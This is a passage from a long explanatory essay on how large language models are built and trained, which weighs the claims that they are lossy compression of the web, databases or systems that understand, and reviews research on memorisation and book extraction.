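# Magic, compressed text or understanding? How to judge claims about what language models do

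## What a language model is, and the claims in dispute

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such networks. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numbers until the network is good at predicting a huge body of text, most of it from the web. They then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. These models can hold a conversation, translate, write software and work through mathematics. People who agree on all of that still disagree about how to describe it. Some call the models magic, while others describe them as a blurry copy of the web, a database, or systems that understand what they read.

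### From text to tokens

Before text reaches the network, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and replaces each token with an ID number. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the usual method, byte-pair encoding, with the text "set new new renew reset renew". The method starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often. Here "n" and "e" occur together four times, so they merge into "ne", which then merges with "w" into "new". Later merges join the space before a word to "r" and then to "e", so counting alone produces a token for the English prefix "re-".

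Real tokenisers make tens of thousands of merges on a very large collection of text, which produces a vocabulary of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Most common English words become single tokens, and rarer ones break into parts. The tokeniser for OpenAI's GPT-4o tends to cut long numbers into chunks of three digits. It keeps "anyhow" whole in mid-sentence but splits it in two when it is capitalised. A 16-word Spanish recipe sentence came to 33 tokens, while its 14-word English translation came to 18. The network receives only the tokens' ID numbers, so it has no direct access to the letters inside a token.

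### From tokens to probabilities

The text so far is called the context. The network replaces each ID number in it with a vector, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers, and passes these vectors through a long series of layers. Each layer computes new vectors from the old ones using the weights (often called parameters), which are numbers set during training. In the transformer, the most widely used design, components called attention heads also mix information from earlier tokens into each later token's vector, so what the network computes for a word depends on the words before it.

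At the end the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, $u_i$. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin give an example in which the context is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has only four words. The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which give probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

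To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the network again. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" is 0.77. The program repeats these steps until it draws a special token that marks the end of the response. Developers can make the draw more or less random by dividing all the scores by a number, called the temperature, before applying the formula. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95. Only the draw is random, because the same weights and context give the same probabilities.

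### Pretraining

Before training, the weights are random, so the predictions are effectively random too. Pretraining adjusts the weights using real text. At each position, the network computes its probabilities, and the training program looks up which token came next and records an error of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave that token. In the example above, the error is about 0.8 (using natural logarithms) if the next word is "all" and about 2.5 if it is "that". A procedure called gradient descent then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase or a small decrease would lower the average error, and shifts the weight slightly in that direction. The program always continues with the true text, whatever the network predicted.

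Training repeats this process on a large scale. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on more than 15 trillion tokens of text. *Closing the Loop* (2026) documents a smaller run of 100,000 updates to the weights, each based on about 2.1 million tokens. The run used about 210 billion tokens in total, which was 9% of the available text, and repeated none of it.

Learning to predict the next word can teach a network more than word order. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with unfinished sentences. Completing "The square root of 4 is" takes arithmetic, "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" takes a fact about literature, and "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" takes the knowledge that all three are flowers. Another of their examples, "The professor said that", shows how a network might also learn a bias, if "he" comes next often enough in the training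 text.

### Later training

Pretraining produces a base model, which does little except continue text. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, it produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." That is a good continuation if the text is a list of exercises. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) says that base models treat instructions "as text to complete rather than commands to execute".

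Instruction tuning deals with this. Developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses, then continue training the network to predict tokens, counting the error only on the responses. They measure error the same way as in pretraining, but on different text.

Preference training changes the measure used to train the model. People, or sometimes another model, compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the classic version, developers use thousands of these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. During reinforcement learning, the language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. A later method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward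 model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The preferred answer need not be a good one. In one widely used dataset, someone asks whether ketchup is a smoothie, and the response marked as better than a plain "Yes" asserts that Americans call every processed food in a bottle a smoothie.

The last stage, reinforcement learning, uses tasks with answers that a program can check, especially mathematics. The model writes out its working and an answer, and a correct answer earns a reward. No existing text supplies the right next token. Training makes working that leads to a correct answer more probable, even if nobody has written it down before. This changes the probabilities of individual words. In a comparison in *ReMiT* (2026), a model after reinforcement learning gave much higher probability to "First", "But", "So" and "Let" than a model with only instruction tuning.

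Like the base model, a finished model outputs probabilities for the next token, one token at a time. But these probabilities are no longer just estimates of how a text from the web would continue.

### Objective, weights and run

Arguments about language models often slide between the objective of training, the contents of the weights afterwards, and the computation in a particular run.

During training, the objective scores a network's outputs regardless of how the network produces them. For example, a network could complete "457 + 3 =" with "460" because its weights store that particular sum or because they store a procedure for adding, and it would get the same score either way. Saying that developers trained a model to predict the next word therefore describes the objective, but not how the model makes its predictions.

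Training produces a model's weights, and nobody writes entries into them. Lemley and Cooper (2026), a law professor and a computer scientist, point out in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that the weights hold statistical relationships from the training data, rather than storing information in the format of a familiar database, and that in some cases these relationships are strong enough for the model to reproduce a work. Most of the dispute is about what these relationships amount to, and whether "copy", "knowledge" or "program" is the right word for them.

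A run applies the model's fixed weights to a particular context. This produces temporary activity inside the network, which can differ greatly between contexts. A user who puts a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task into the prompt will often get better answers without changing any weights, but the improvement is lost when the conversation ends. Researchers call this in-context learning, which is a little unfortunate because "learning" elsewhere means a change in the weights.

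### Model and product

A chatbot, too, is more than a bare network. The product puts a system prompt before the user's question to set the model's role and tone (Claude's runs to thousands of tokens). It may also connect the model to a search engine, a calculator or a company's database. The model itself still only produces tokens. Some of those tokens form commands, which the surrounding software carries out before adding the results to the context.

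Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from ReAct, an early scheme of this kind. The model is asked which device, other than the Apple Remote, can control the program that the remote was originally designed for. It writes a command to search for "Apple Remote" and gets back text that includes the program's name, Front Row. A search for "Front Row" finds no page with that title but returns a list of similar titles. The model then writes a command to search for "Front Row (software)", gets the right page and answers that the keyboard function keys can control the program.

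We can't tell from the trace whether the weights hold that fact, because the answer was already in the context when the model gave it. A system with search can also check a draft answer against a page it finds, while the bare model has only its weights and its context. So anyone who claims that "the AI looked it up" or "the AI knew" needs to specify where the information was stored, and a test of the whole product can be a poor test of the network inside it.

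### Tools for looking inside

A model's answers are behavioural evidence. Interpretability researchers look for mechanistic evidence, which comes from the model's weights and internal activity.

A feature is a direction in the internal activity that responds to a particular property of the input. The simplest example comes from word2vec, a small network that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google built in 2013 to give each word a vector. In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2023) recounts their finding that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". The same step works for other pairs, so there is a direction that corresponds to gender.

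A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from the model's activity. For example, they might record the vectors for thousands of nouns and train a classifier to tell, from the vector alone, which nouns are objects of a verb. If it succeeds on new sentences, the activity carries that information. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning used similar methods to find whole parse trees, which are diagrams of which words depend on which, in work that Jurafsky and Martin summarise.

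That leaves open whether the network uses the information. Researchers test this with an intervention, in which they change the activity and see how the output changes. Suppose a model continues "The king said that" with "he". If adding the gender direction to the activity partway through the run makes the model continue with "she" instead, the direction plays a part in producing the word.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Manning and colleagues found attention heads that link a direct object to its verb. In "it goes on to plug a few diversified mutual funds", for example, such a head connects "funds" with "plug". The head is one component, and it would form a circuit together with later components that use this link to predict the next word.

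*Reify This* (Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht, 2026) disputes the premise of this research, arguing that it treats abstractions and statistical artefacts as if they were concrete things.

### The claims

Some of the claims in dispute are mainly about a model's weights and others are about what happens when the model runs, so more than one of them could be true.

In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) describes ChatGPT as a lossy compression of the web. On this view, it keeps much of the information but discards the exact words, and gives back an approximation in fluent prose. Chiang regards its fabrications as compression artefacts, plausible but wrong, like the output of a photocopier that, to save space, labelled three rooms of different sizes with the same floor area.

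The journalist Alex Reisner (2026) argues in The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* that a model does not absorb information as a human mind does, but is essentially a "huge database of contexts" and their most likely next tokens. Researchers have extracted nearly complete books from such models, and the article's sub-headline states his conclusion that they "don't 'learn'—they copy".

Chollet also compares a model to a database that holds facts and millions of small "vector programs", functions that turn one internal vector into another. In his comparison, a prompt is a query that selects a program and supplies its input. Because the database is continuous, users can retrieve more than was put into it, though not all of it will be accurate.

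People who call language models magic in the strong sense claim that the models have abilities their training cannot explain. Others use the word more lightly, as when Chollet calls it "pure magic" that a model can rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare.

People who say that models understand claim that a network that learns to predict text well enough comes to grasp what the text is about and uses that grasp in its answers. This claim doesn't depend on any view about consciousness. The Yale linguist Tom McCoy makes a narrower claim of this kind. He thinks advanced models pick up symbolic structure from vast amounts of data. According to Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026), he compares this to a pointillist painting, where the dots look like little up close but form patterns from a few steps back.

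## Compression: what the word means and how far it fits

Compression has more mathematics behind it than the other disputed descriptions. An uncontested theorem connects prediction with lossless compression. But Chiang's claim that ChatGPT is a blurred copy of the web is about lossy compression, so the theorem doesn't settle it.

### From probabilities to bits

Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948 on the idea that improbable events carry more information than probable ones. An event of probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits. A fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit, an event with a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits, and an event that is certain carries none. An ideal code uses exactly $-\log_2 p$ bits for each event.

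Suppose a text has three tokens, and a language model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 as it reaches each one. The ideal code length for the text is

$$-\log_2\tfrac{1}{2}-\log_2\tfrac{1}{4}-\log_2\tfrac{1}{8}=1+2+3=6\ \text{bits}$$

Arithmetic coding, which dates from 1976, reaches this length by turning the text into a single number between 0 and 1. The encoder divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment for each token in the vocabulary, with each segment as wide as that token's probability. It keeps the segment for the text's actual first token, then divides that segment the same way for the next token. In the example, the first token's segment might run from 0 to 1/2. The second token's segment is a quarter of that and might run from 1/8 to 1/4, and the third token's is an eighth of the second's and might run from 15/64 to 16/64. In binary, the numbers in this last segment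 are exactly those that begin 0.001111, so the six digits 001111 are enough to identify the text.

The decoder runs the same model and gets the same probabilities. It finds the token whose segment contains the number, writes that token down, adds it to the context and runs the model again. This recovers the text exactly if both sides compute identical probabilities and the decoder knows where to stop. When the probabilities are less convenient than these, the code for the whole text is less than two bits longer than the ideal.

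The error that pretraining records is the ideal code length, measured in natural logarithms. Dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits, so after "So long and thanks for", the errors of 0.8 for "all" and 2.5 for "that" become 1.2 and 3.6 bits. The average error over a text, in bits, is therefore the average number of bits per token needed to store the text using the model. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) write in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that current training protocols have a maximum-compression objective. The real unpredictability of the source limits how far any code can compress it. According to Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, Shannon estimated this limit at about 1 bit per character for written English.

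The theorem also works in reverse. If adding a certain letter to a file makes the compressed version $k$ bits longer, we can treat that letter as having a probability of $2^{-k}$. Delétang and colleagues used gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, in this way to generate the right-hand halves of photographs, but the results were mostly noise.

A language model is a compressor in the sense that every predictor is one, and in the same sense gzip is a predictor. In arithmetic coding, the compressed file is the string of bits, and the weights are part of the program that compresses and decompresses the text. That text could have been written after the model was trained. The theorem does not imply that the weights are a compressed version of the training data.

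### How well models compress, and what to count

Delétang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested this on three 1-gigabyte datasets: Wikipedia text, small greyscale patches of photographs, and speech from audiobooks. Their largest model was Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights. They compared it with the general-purpose compressors gzip and LZMA2, and with PNG and FLAC, lossless formats for images and audio. The figures below are compressed sizes as a percentage of the original, so lower is better.

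| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

(The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla even better results of 43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech. It beats PNG and FLAC on either set of figures.)

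The text result is hard to interpret, because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia. The image and speech results are more informative, because Chinchilla was trained on text and is unlikely to have stored these files. It compressed them by picking up the regularities in each 2,048-byte piece as it went along, which is in-context learning. The small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, could not do this, and its "compressed" images were more than twice as large as the originals.

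The figure for Chinchilla in the last column is so large because it includes the model's size. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, which is 140 times the size of the 1-gigabyte file. The small transformer takes up only a few megabytes and still compresses better than LZMA2 when its size is included. Delétang and colleagues found that each amount of data has a best model size, beyond which extra weights add more to the total size than they remove from the compressed data, and that a large model could only reduce the total size when compressing terabytes of data.

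Researchers disagree about whether to count the weights, as *Information Compression in the AI Era* (2024) notes. The answer depends on the purpose. The *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, a long-running prize for compressing Wikipedia, counts the length of the decompressor, because otherwise an entrant could hide the whole text inside it. Someone who wants to know how well a model predicts unfamiliar text can leave the weights out. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this when they measured how many bits per character 31 public models needed for recently collected web pages, code and mathematics papers. Models that needed fewer bits generally scored higher on benchmarks in the same area, and the correlation between bits and scores was about −0.95. More training or better data could improve both measures, but stored copies are a poor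 explanation when the text is new.

Another method, prequential coding, counts everything without sending the weights. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and the same training script. The sender encodes a first batch of text using the network's poor initial predictions. Both sides then train on that batch, and the sender encodes the next batch with the slightly better network. The receiver ends up with the same weights because it has repeated the training. The total message length is the sum of the training errors along the way, plus the length of the script.

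This is relevant to the claim that models only store text. In a single pass through the data, the network predicts each token before training on it. Storing a passage can therefore help the network predict that passage only if it appears again later in the data, as many passages on the web do. For passages with no earlier copy, the error falls only if what the network learned from earlier texts also applies to them.

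### Lossy compression needs a measure of error

A lossy compressor throws information away, and Shannon's theory describes the trade-off with two quantities. The rate is the number of bits kept. The distortion, $D$, is the average error in the reconstruction, according to some measure $d$ that the designer has to choose. The lowest possible rate at a given level of distortion is

$$R(D)=\min_{p(z\mid x):\ \mathbb{E}[d(x,z)]\le D} I(X;Z)$$

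Here $X$ is the original, $Z$ is the reconstruction, and $I(X;Z)$ is their mutual information, the number of bits that one gives about the other. The minimum is over all ways of encoding $X$ that keep the average error within $D$. For example, storing a run of fair coin flips exactly takes 1 bit per flip, but half a bit per flip is enough if 11% of the flips can be wrong.

The choice of $d$ determines what gets thrown away. Conklin's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* gives the example of a photograph that would take up 25 megabytes as raw pixels but takes up 3 as a JPEG. JPEG drops slight colour variations that people hardly see, and MP3 drops sounds that people can't hear. An MP3 of a dog whistle would probably lose the whistle itself, so the file would be useless for a dog even though it is a good compression by the standard of human hearing.

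Calling a language model a lossy compression therefore leaves three things to specify: the source, the decoder and the measure of error.

### Chiang's argument

Chiang's essay is more careful than its title, and it includes a concession to the other side. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A model takes up far less space than the text it learned from, so it can't hold all of that text word for word.
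2. It holds statistical regularities instead, and fills the gaps by interpolation, much as image software estimates a missing pixel from the pixels around it.
3. Its fabrications are compression artefacts, and they are hard to spot because the output is always fluent.
4. The best compression can require understanding. For a file of a million worked sums, the smallest version would probably contain a calculator program rather than the sums.
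5. GPT-3 had not worked out the principles of arithmetic, however. It was good at adding two-digit numbers and much worse with longer ones, even though the web is full of explanations of how to carry. Its grasp of other subjects is probably superficial too.
6. People miss this because the model paraphrases. Teachers take rewording as a sign that a student has learned something, so a lossy copy of a text looks more intelligent than an exact one.

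The point about size is correct for the training data as a whole. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, while its training text ran to tens of terabytes. But Chiang's claim that anyone who looks for an exact sequence will find only an approximation is too strong, since researchers have extracted whole books from some models. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a legal analysis, amends the analogy to say that some parts of the JPEG are blurrier than others.

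The analogy is also useful in practice. The software developer Willison (2025) calls a model a "lossy encyclopedia" and recommends learning which questions need more detail than the model retains. For a request such as a starter project for a specific microcontroller and display, he would put a correct example in the prompt rather than rely on the model for the settings.

The JPEG analogy works less well as an account of fabrication. A JPEG artefact is an error in the copy of a particular picture and can be checked against the original, but when a model invents a court case, there may be no original. The measure of error used in pretraining gives a better explanation. Suppose a model has to complete a sentence about an obscure treaty, and it spreads its probability evenly over 16 possible years, one of which is correct. Its error is 4 bits at the year and zero in the rest of the sentence.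 A random draw then produces a fluent sentence with a definite year, which will be wrong 15 times out of 16. A blurred photograph looks blurred where detail is missing, but this sentence doesn't show the model's uncertainty, because the draw keeps one year and discards the probabilities.

The decoders differ too, because a JPEG decoder turns one file into one picture, while a language model's output depends on a prompt. A user can ask for something that has no original, such as a translation of an email written today, and then the distance between the output and its source has no clear meaning.

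The analogy fits even less well after later training. Conklin points out that after preference training, a response counts as an error if people like it less. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems has no source text. "A blurry JPEG of the web" is therefore a fairer description of a base model than of the chatbot built from it.

### Blurred copy or frozen concentrate

*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, suggested a different analogy a week after Chiang's essay appeared. Lossy compression is meant to recreate the original picture, but ChatGPT doesn't need to recreate the existing Wikipedia article on a topic, because there are many ways to write a good one. The post proposes treating everything people have written as one random sample of what they could have written. In this analogy, training removes the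 randomness, as a factory removes water from orange juice, and generating text adds new randomness.

The post makes this precise using Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity $K(x)$ of a text $x$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. One can often split that length in two, by finding a short program $p$ that describes a whole set of $m$ texts, with $x$ as a typical member:

$$|p|+\log_2 m\approx K(x)$$

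The first term is the concentrate, and the second is the water. A thousand coin flips are nearly all water, because the set contains every sequence of a thousand flips, and picking one out takes 1,000 bits. The first thousand digits of π are all concentrate, because a short program produces them exactly and leaves nothing to choose. For an encyclopedia article, the facts and conventions belong in $p$, and the particular choice of words belongs in the second term. An ideal model would hold $p$ and draw a member of the set at random.

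A commenter under the post defended Chiang, arguing that if the "original picture" is the knowledge and grammar in the text rather than the exact words, then ChatGPT does try to reproduce it, with some loss. The commenter is right that both analogies fit within rate-distortion theory, but the analogies differ in how they measure error. On the concentrate view, a new wording is not an error, but a false statement still is, because it falls outside the set of good articles. This measure seems closer to what people want from a model, though it makes fabrications no less serious. The post itself says that no algorithm can always find the ideal $p$, so practical systems will make mistakes.

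Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program takes to run, which matters a great deal for a real network. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) separates structure from randomness for a learner with limited computing power. It considers the models that such a learner can run and selects the one that gives the shortest total description of the data. The information in that model is the data's "epiplexity", and the rest is randomness for this learner. Shuffling the pixels of an animal photograph produces an image with plenty of randomness and almost no epiplexity. A rough measure of epiplexity is the area between a network's error curve during training and the curve's final level. This is the part of the prequential code length that went into learning.

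One of their results is that the best model for a learner with limited computing power can contain more structure than the process that generated the data, which a degraded copy of that process could not. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a few simple rules determine how cells on a grid switch on and off. An observer with unlimited computing power could just apply the rules. A limited one does better by learning things that aren't written in the rules, such as which patterns emerge, including "gliders" that travel across the grid, and what happens when they meet.

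### What a network keeps while it runs

The strongest recent case for describing models as lossy compression comes from Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*. They use the information bottleneck, a version of rate-distortion theory from 2000. Let $X$ be the text a network has read, $Z$ the vectors it computes from that text, and $Y$ the text that follows. The best vectors minimise

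$$I(X;Z)-\beta\, I(Y;Z)$$

The first term, called complexity, is how much information the vectors retain about the input. The second, expressivity, is how much information they carry about what comes next. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. When $\beta$ is zero, the best choice is to discard everything, and as it grows, it becomes better to keep any detail that helps prediction. "The film was" and "the movie was" have much the same continuations, so an efficient network would give them similar vectors and lose the difference.

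Conklin and colleagues estimated these quantities by running models on 10,000 samples of web text. They sorted each vector by its direction, using 100 random reference points, and compared the spread of directions over all the text with the spread for a given token or short sequence. If the vectors for one token point the same way while those for different tokens point different ways, they carry a lot of information about the token.

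OLMo2 7B, an open model with published snapshots from throughout its training, went through two phases. At first, its vectors carried more and more information about the text to come. Then, at about the time the training error began to level off, they started to lose information about the current token while keeping most of their information about the text to come. The 32-billion-weight version did the same. The 1-billion-weight version went through only the first phase and drifted slowly away from efficient compression.

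They then compared 47 open models on six benchmarks. Expressivity alone had almost no correlation with the scores (0.08), but the ratio of expressivity to complexity had a correlation of 0.52. So models that kept less surplus detail for each bit of useful information tended to do better. This held for mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not for following instructions. The scores correlated even more strongly (0.76) with how much information the vectors carried about which of two responses people preferred.

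These results have several limits:

- **Context.** Most of the estimates treat $X$ as a single token, and none go beyond four, because longer sequences recur too rarely to measure. A model's context can run to many thousands of tokens.
- **The bound.** The claim that models approach "optimal" compression depends on a simplified limit, the line where complexity equals expressivity. The true limit can be stricter, and the method for computing it broke down for vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. The simplified limit also assumes that the vectors depend only on $X$, which isn't so when $X$ is one token and the vectors reflect earlier ones as well.
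- **Causation.** Better data could produce both tidier vectors and higher scores. Earlier studies of small networks also found that the second phase can depend on technical details of the network, and that networks can generalise without it.

Even if we accept its results, the study measures something different from what Chiang describes. Its $X$ is a passage in the context and its $Z$ is temporary activity, so it shows what a network keeps of its input during a run. Chiang's claim is about the text that the weights hold after training. A model could have memorised many novels and still give "film" and "movie" nearly the same vector. In his companion essay, Conklin also describes the weights as a compression of the training text. He may well be right, but the study does not test this.

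The study does change what "lossy" implies. Chiang treats the loss as a defect that fluent prose conceals, whereas Conklin argues that discarding detail is how a model generalises. In a format that keeps everything, the data for two recordings of the same song might have almost nothing in common. A format that drops what doesn't matter represents them similarly, so whatever works for one is likely to work for the other. On this account, a model has to discard some detail to be competent, and the important question is whether it discards the right detail.

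### Does "just compression" count against understanding?

The phrase "just compression" suggests that compressing something and understanding it are alternatives. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, test this with a case from astronomy. Tycho Brahe spent two decades recording the positions of the planets, and Johannes Kepler reduced his records to three laws. A stenographer could also have compressed the same records by rewriting them in shorthand, but only Kepler could have predicted where Venus would be a month later.

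Kepler used regularities in the motion of the planets, while the stenographer used regularities in the way Brahe wrote things down. Even a zip program responds to structure, in the form of repeated strings and common symbols. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression alone doesn't show what the compressor has grasped, and that we should ask "the structure of what?" For a language model, the answer could include which words tend to occur together, the grammar of English, and the things the text is about. They add that grammar is still structure in text, but much deeper than word counts.

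Chiang's example of the sums shows how compression can favour the deeper kind. The total length of a compressed file is

$$L(M)+L(D\mid M)$$

where $L(M)$ is the length of the model and $L(D\mid M)$ is the length of the data once the decoder has the model. Take a million additions of two random five-digit numbers. The questions cost about 33 bits each by any method, because random numbers don't compress. The answers cost about 17 bits each for a program that can't add, which comes to about 2 megabytes, and nothing for a program that can. A program for addition takes up perhaps a few hundred bytes, while a table of every possible sum would need 8.1 billion entries. Here the shortest file is the one that contains the rule.

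Some people draw a very strong conclusion from this. According to Queloz and Beckmann, Ilya Sutskever, a leading architect of today's models, holds that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. In his example, naming the culprit in a detective story requires a grasp of the facts, lies and motives. *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (2025) argues similarly that if error keeps falling as models grow, a finite model trained on much of the web may have to learn about causes. It leaves open whether language models really store causal mechanisms and reuse them.

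The first problem with inferring understanding from good prediction is that pretraining minimises only $L(D\mid M)$. Apart from mild penalties on large weights, the objective doesn't reward a shorter model, so a network with billions of weights can reduce its error by learning many narrow regularities where a programmer would write one rule. Queloz and Beckmann expect systems trained purely for accuracy to develop models that predict well but are too complicated for anyone to state or teach.

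The other is that the average error can hide the cases that matter. Suppose a novel of 100,000 tokens has six suspects. Encoding the culprit's name takes almost no bits for a model that has solved the case, and 2.6 bits for one that guesses evenly among the suspects. Averaged over the whole book, the difference is less than 0.00003 bits per token. Training may still respond to differences this small over a large enough library, and Sutskever's argument depends on that. But nobody could tell from a low average error whether a model had solved the case.

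So compressing text neither counts against understanding nor establishes it. To turn "just compression" into an objection, a critic has to show that the model captures only regularities in wording on the subject in question. Chiang offered such evidence by pointing to GPT-3's mistakes with long sums. His evidence was the mistakes themselves, since GPT-3 would still have been a compression of its training text if it had added long numbers reliably. The mistakes also come from one model from 2020 and concern one subject, and researchers can directly examine what later models compute when they add.

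## Memorisation: when a model holds a copy of a text

Nobody can point to the weights that hold a particular novel, so researchers usually look for stored text by prompting the model with part of a training text and checking whether it continues with the rest. But a match doesn't always mean that the model stored the text. A model will write "cat" a thousand times on request, and a model that can calculate will give all 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰, even if neither text was in its training data.

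### Separating memorisation from generalisation

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, use cases like these to argue for a definition that subtracts whatever general knowledge would supply. They measure this in bits, using the code lengths of lossless compression. Their method compares the trained model with a reference model, which stands in for general knowledge of such texts. If the reference model needs more bits to encode a passage $x$ than the trained model does, the difference is what the trained model has memorised:

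$$\text{mem}(x)=\log_2\frac{\max\{p_{\text{trained}}(x),\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability each model gives the whole passage. Suppose a 50-token passage takes 150 bits to encode with the reference model and only 10 with the trained model. The trained model has memorised 140 bits of the passage. The 31-digit number takes hardly any bits with either model if the reference model can calculate, so the measured memorisation is close to zero even if the sum appeared in the training data. Morris and colleagues call the information measured this way "unintended memorisation". They use "generalisation" for the information a model holds about the process that produces such texts.

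The result depends on the reference model. In one version of the test on English text, the reference was a larger model trained on a much bigger collection that included the same passages. If the reference model has memorised a Bible verse, the test counts that verse as general knowledge. That may be reasonable for such a widely quoted text, but where to draw the line around general knowledge is partly a choice.

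To measure how much a model can store, Morris and colleagues first trained small transformers, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on data that made generalisation impossible. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so general knowledge could not help to predict it. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. If a sequence can be encoded in fewer bits using the trained model, the model must have stored the difference.

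Models with enough room stored small sets completely. As the sets grew, the total amount stored rose and then levelled off, and the researchers took this plateau as the model's capacity. One model with 6.86 million weights reached about 25 million bits, enough for some 35,700 sequences. Across model sizes, capacity was about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision went unused. The measured capacity is a lower bound for these networks, because training doesn't find the best possible weights.

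The second set of experiments used FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages, from which the researchers carefully removed duplicates. Here generalisation was possible, and the models shifted towards it once the training set outgrew their capacity. As the set approached that size, their predictions of new text got worse, and beyond it they rapidly improved. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room for each passage has to share information between passages, and that this leads it to general patterns. (They connect the change with "grokking", a late switch from memorising to generalising.)

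They also tried to extract the passages by prompting the models with the first 32 tokens of each. Models trained on very small sets reproduced every passage. The success rate fell as the sets grew, and with the largest sets it almost matched the rate for passages the models had never seen. So when the training set was large enough and had no duplicates, the extracted passages were ones the model could have predicted without training on them.

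### How much fits in the weights

Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, its capacity would be

$$8\times10^{9}\times3.6\approx2.9\times10^{10}\ \text{bits}\approx3.6\ \text{GB}$$

That is about 0.002 bits for each training token. Storing ordinary prose takes far more, even for a model that already predicts English well. If we assume 3 bits per token, the model could store less than 0.1% of its training text, even using all its capacity.

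At 3 bits per token, the same 3.6 GB would hold 9.6 billion tokens, or about 96,000 novels of 100,000 tokens each. A single novel would take up around 40 kilobytes. The model could therefore hold a copy of any particular book, even though it is too small to have stored most of its training text.

This calculation extrapolates from small models, since the model in the example has 400 times as many weights as the largest network in the random-string experiments. Lemley and Cooper warn that the training conditions were also very different from those of commercial models, and that press coverage misread the 3.6 bits as a general fact about language models. One difference is that commercial developers usually repeat most of their training text far less often than the experiments did. The experiments ran for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, so they repeated a set of 8 million sequences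 about 250 times. Even then, one model stored only a little over half of what it had stored from smaller sets.

The conclusion about most of the text doesn't depend on a precise figure, though. Even with ten times the capacity, the 8-billion-weight model could store less than 1% of its training data.

Some evidence also comes from larger models. Morris and colleagues studied membership inference, which means guessing from a model's error on a passage whether the passage was in its training data. They fitted a formula to their small models and used it to predict the results for models with up to 1.5 billion weights. The predictions were roughly right, though off by up to nine points in the middle of the range. For current models, which train on a hundred or more tokens per weight, the formula predicts that guesses about an average passage will be no better than chance.

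### Whole books

An average can hide a passage that the model has memorised. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) looked at individual books instead. They tested 14 models that anyone can download, using 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. They picked half of the books at random and chose the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta.

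For each book, they took a window of 100 tokens, moved it forward by 10 characters and repeated this to the end. That gives about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. In each window, the first 50 tokens serve as the prompt. The researchers then calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50, which is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

$$p=\prod_{t=51}^{100} p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

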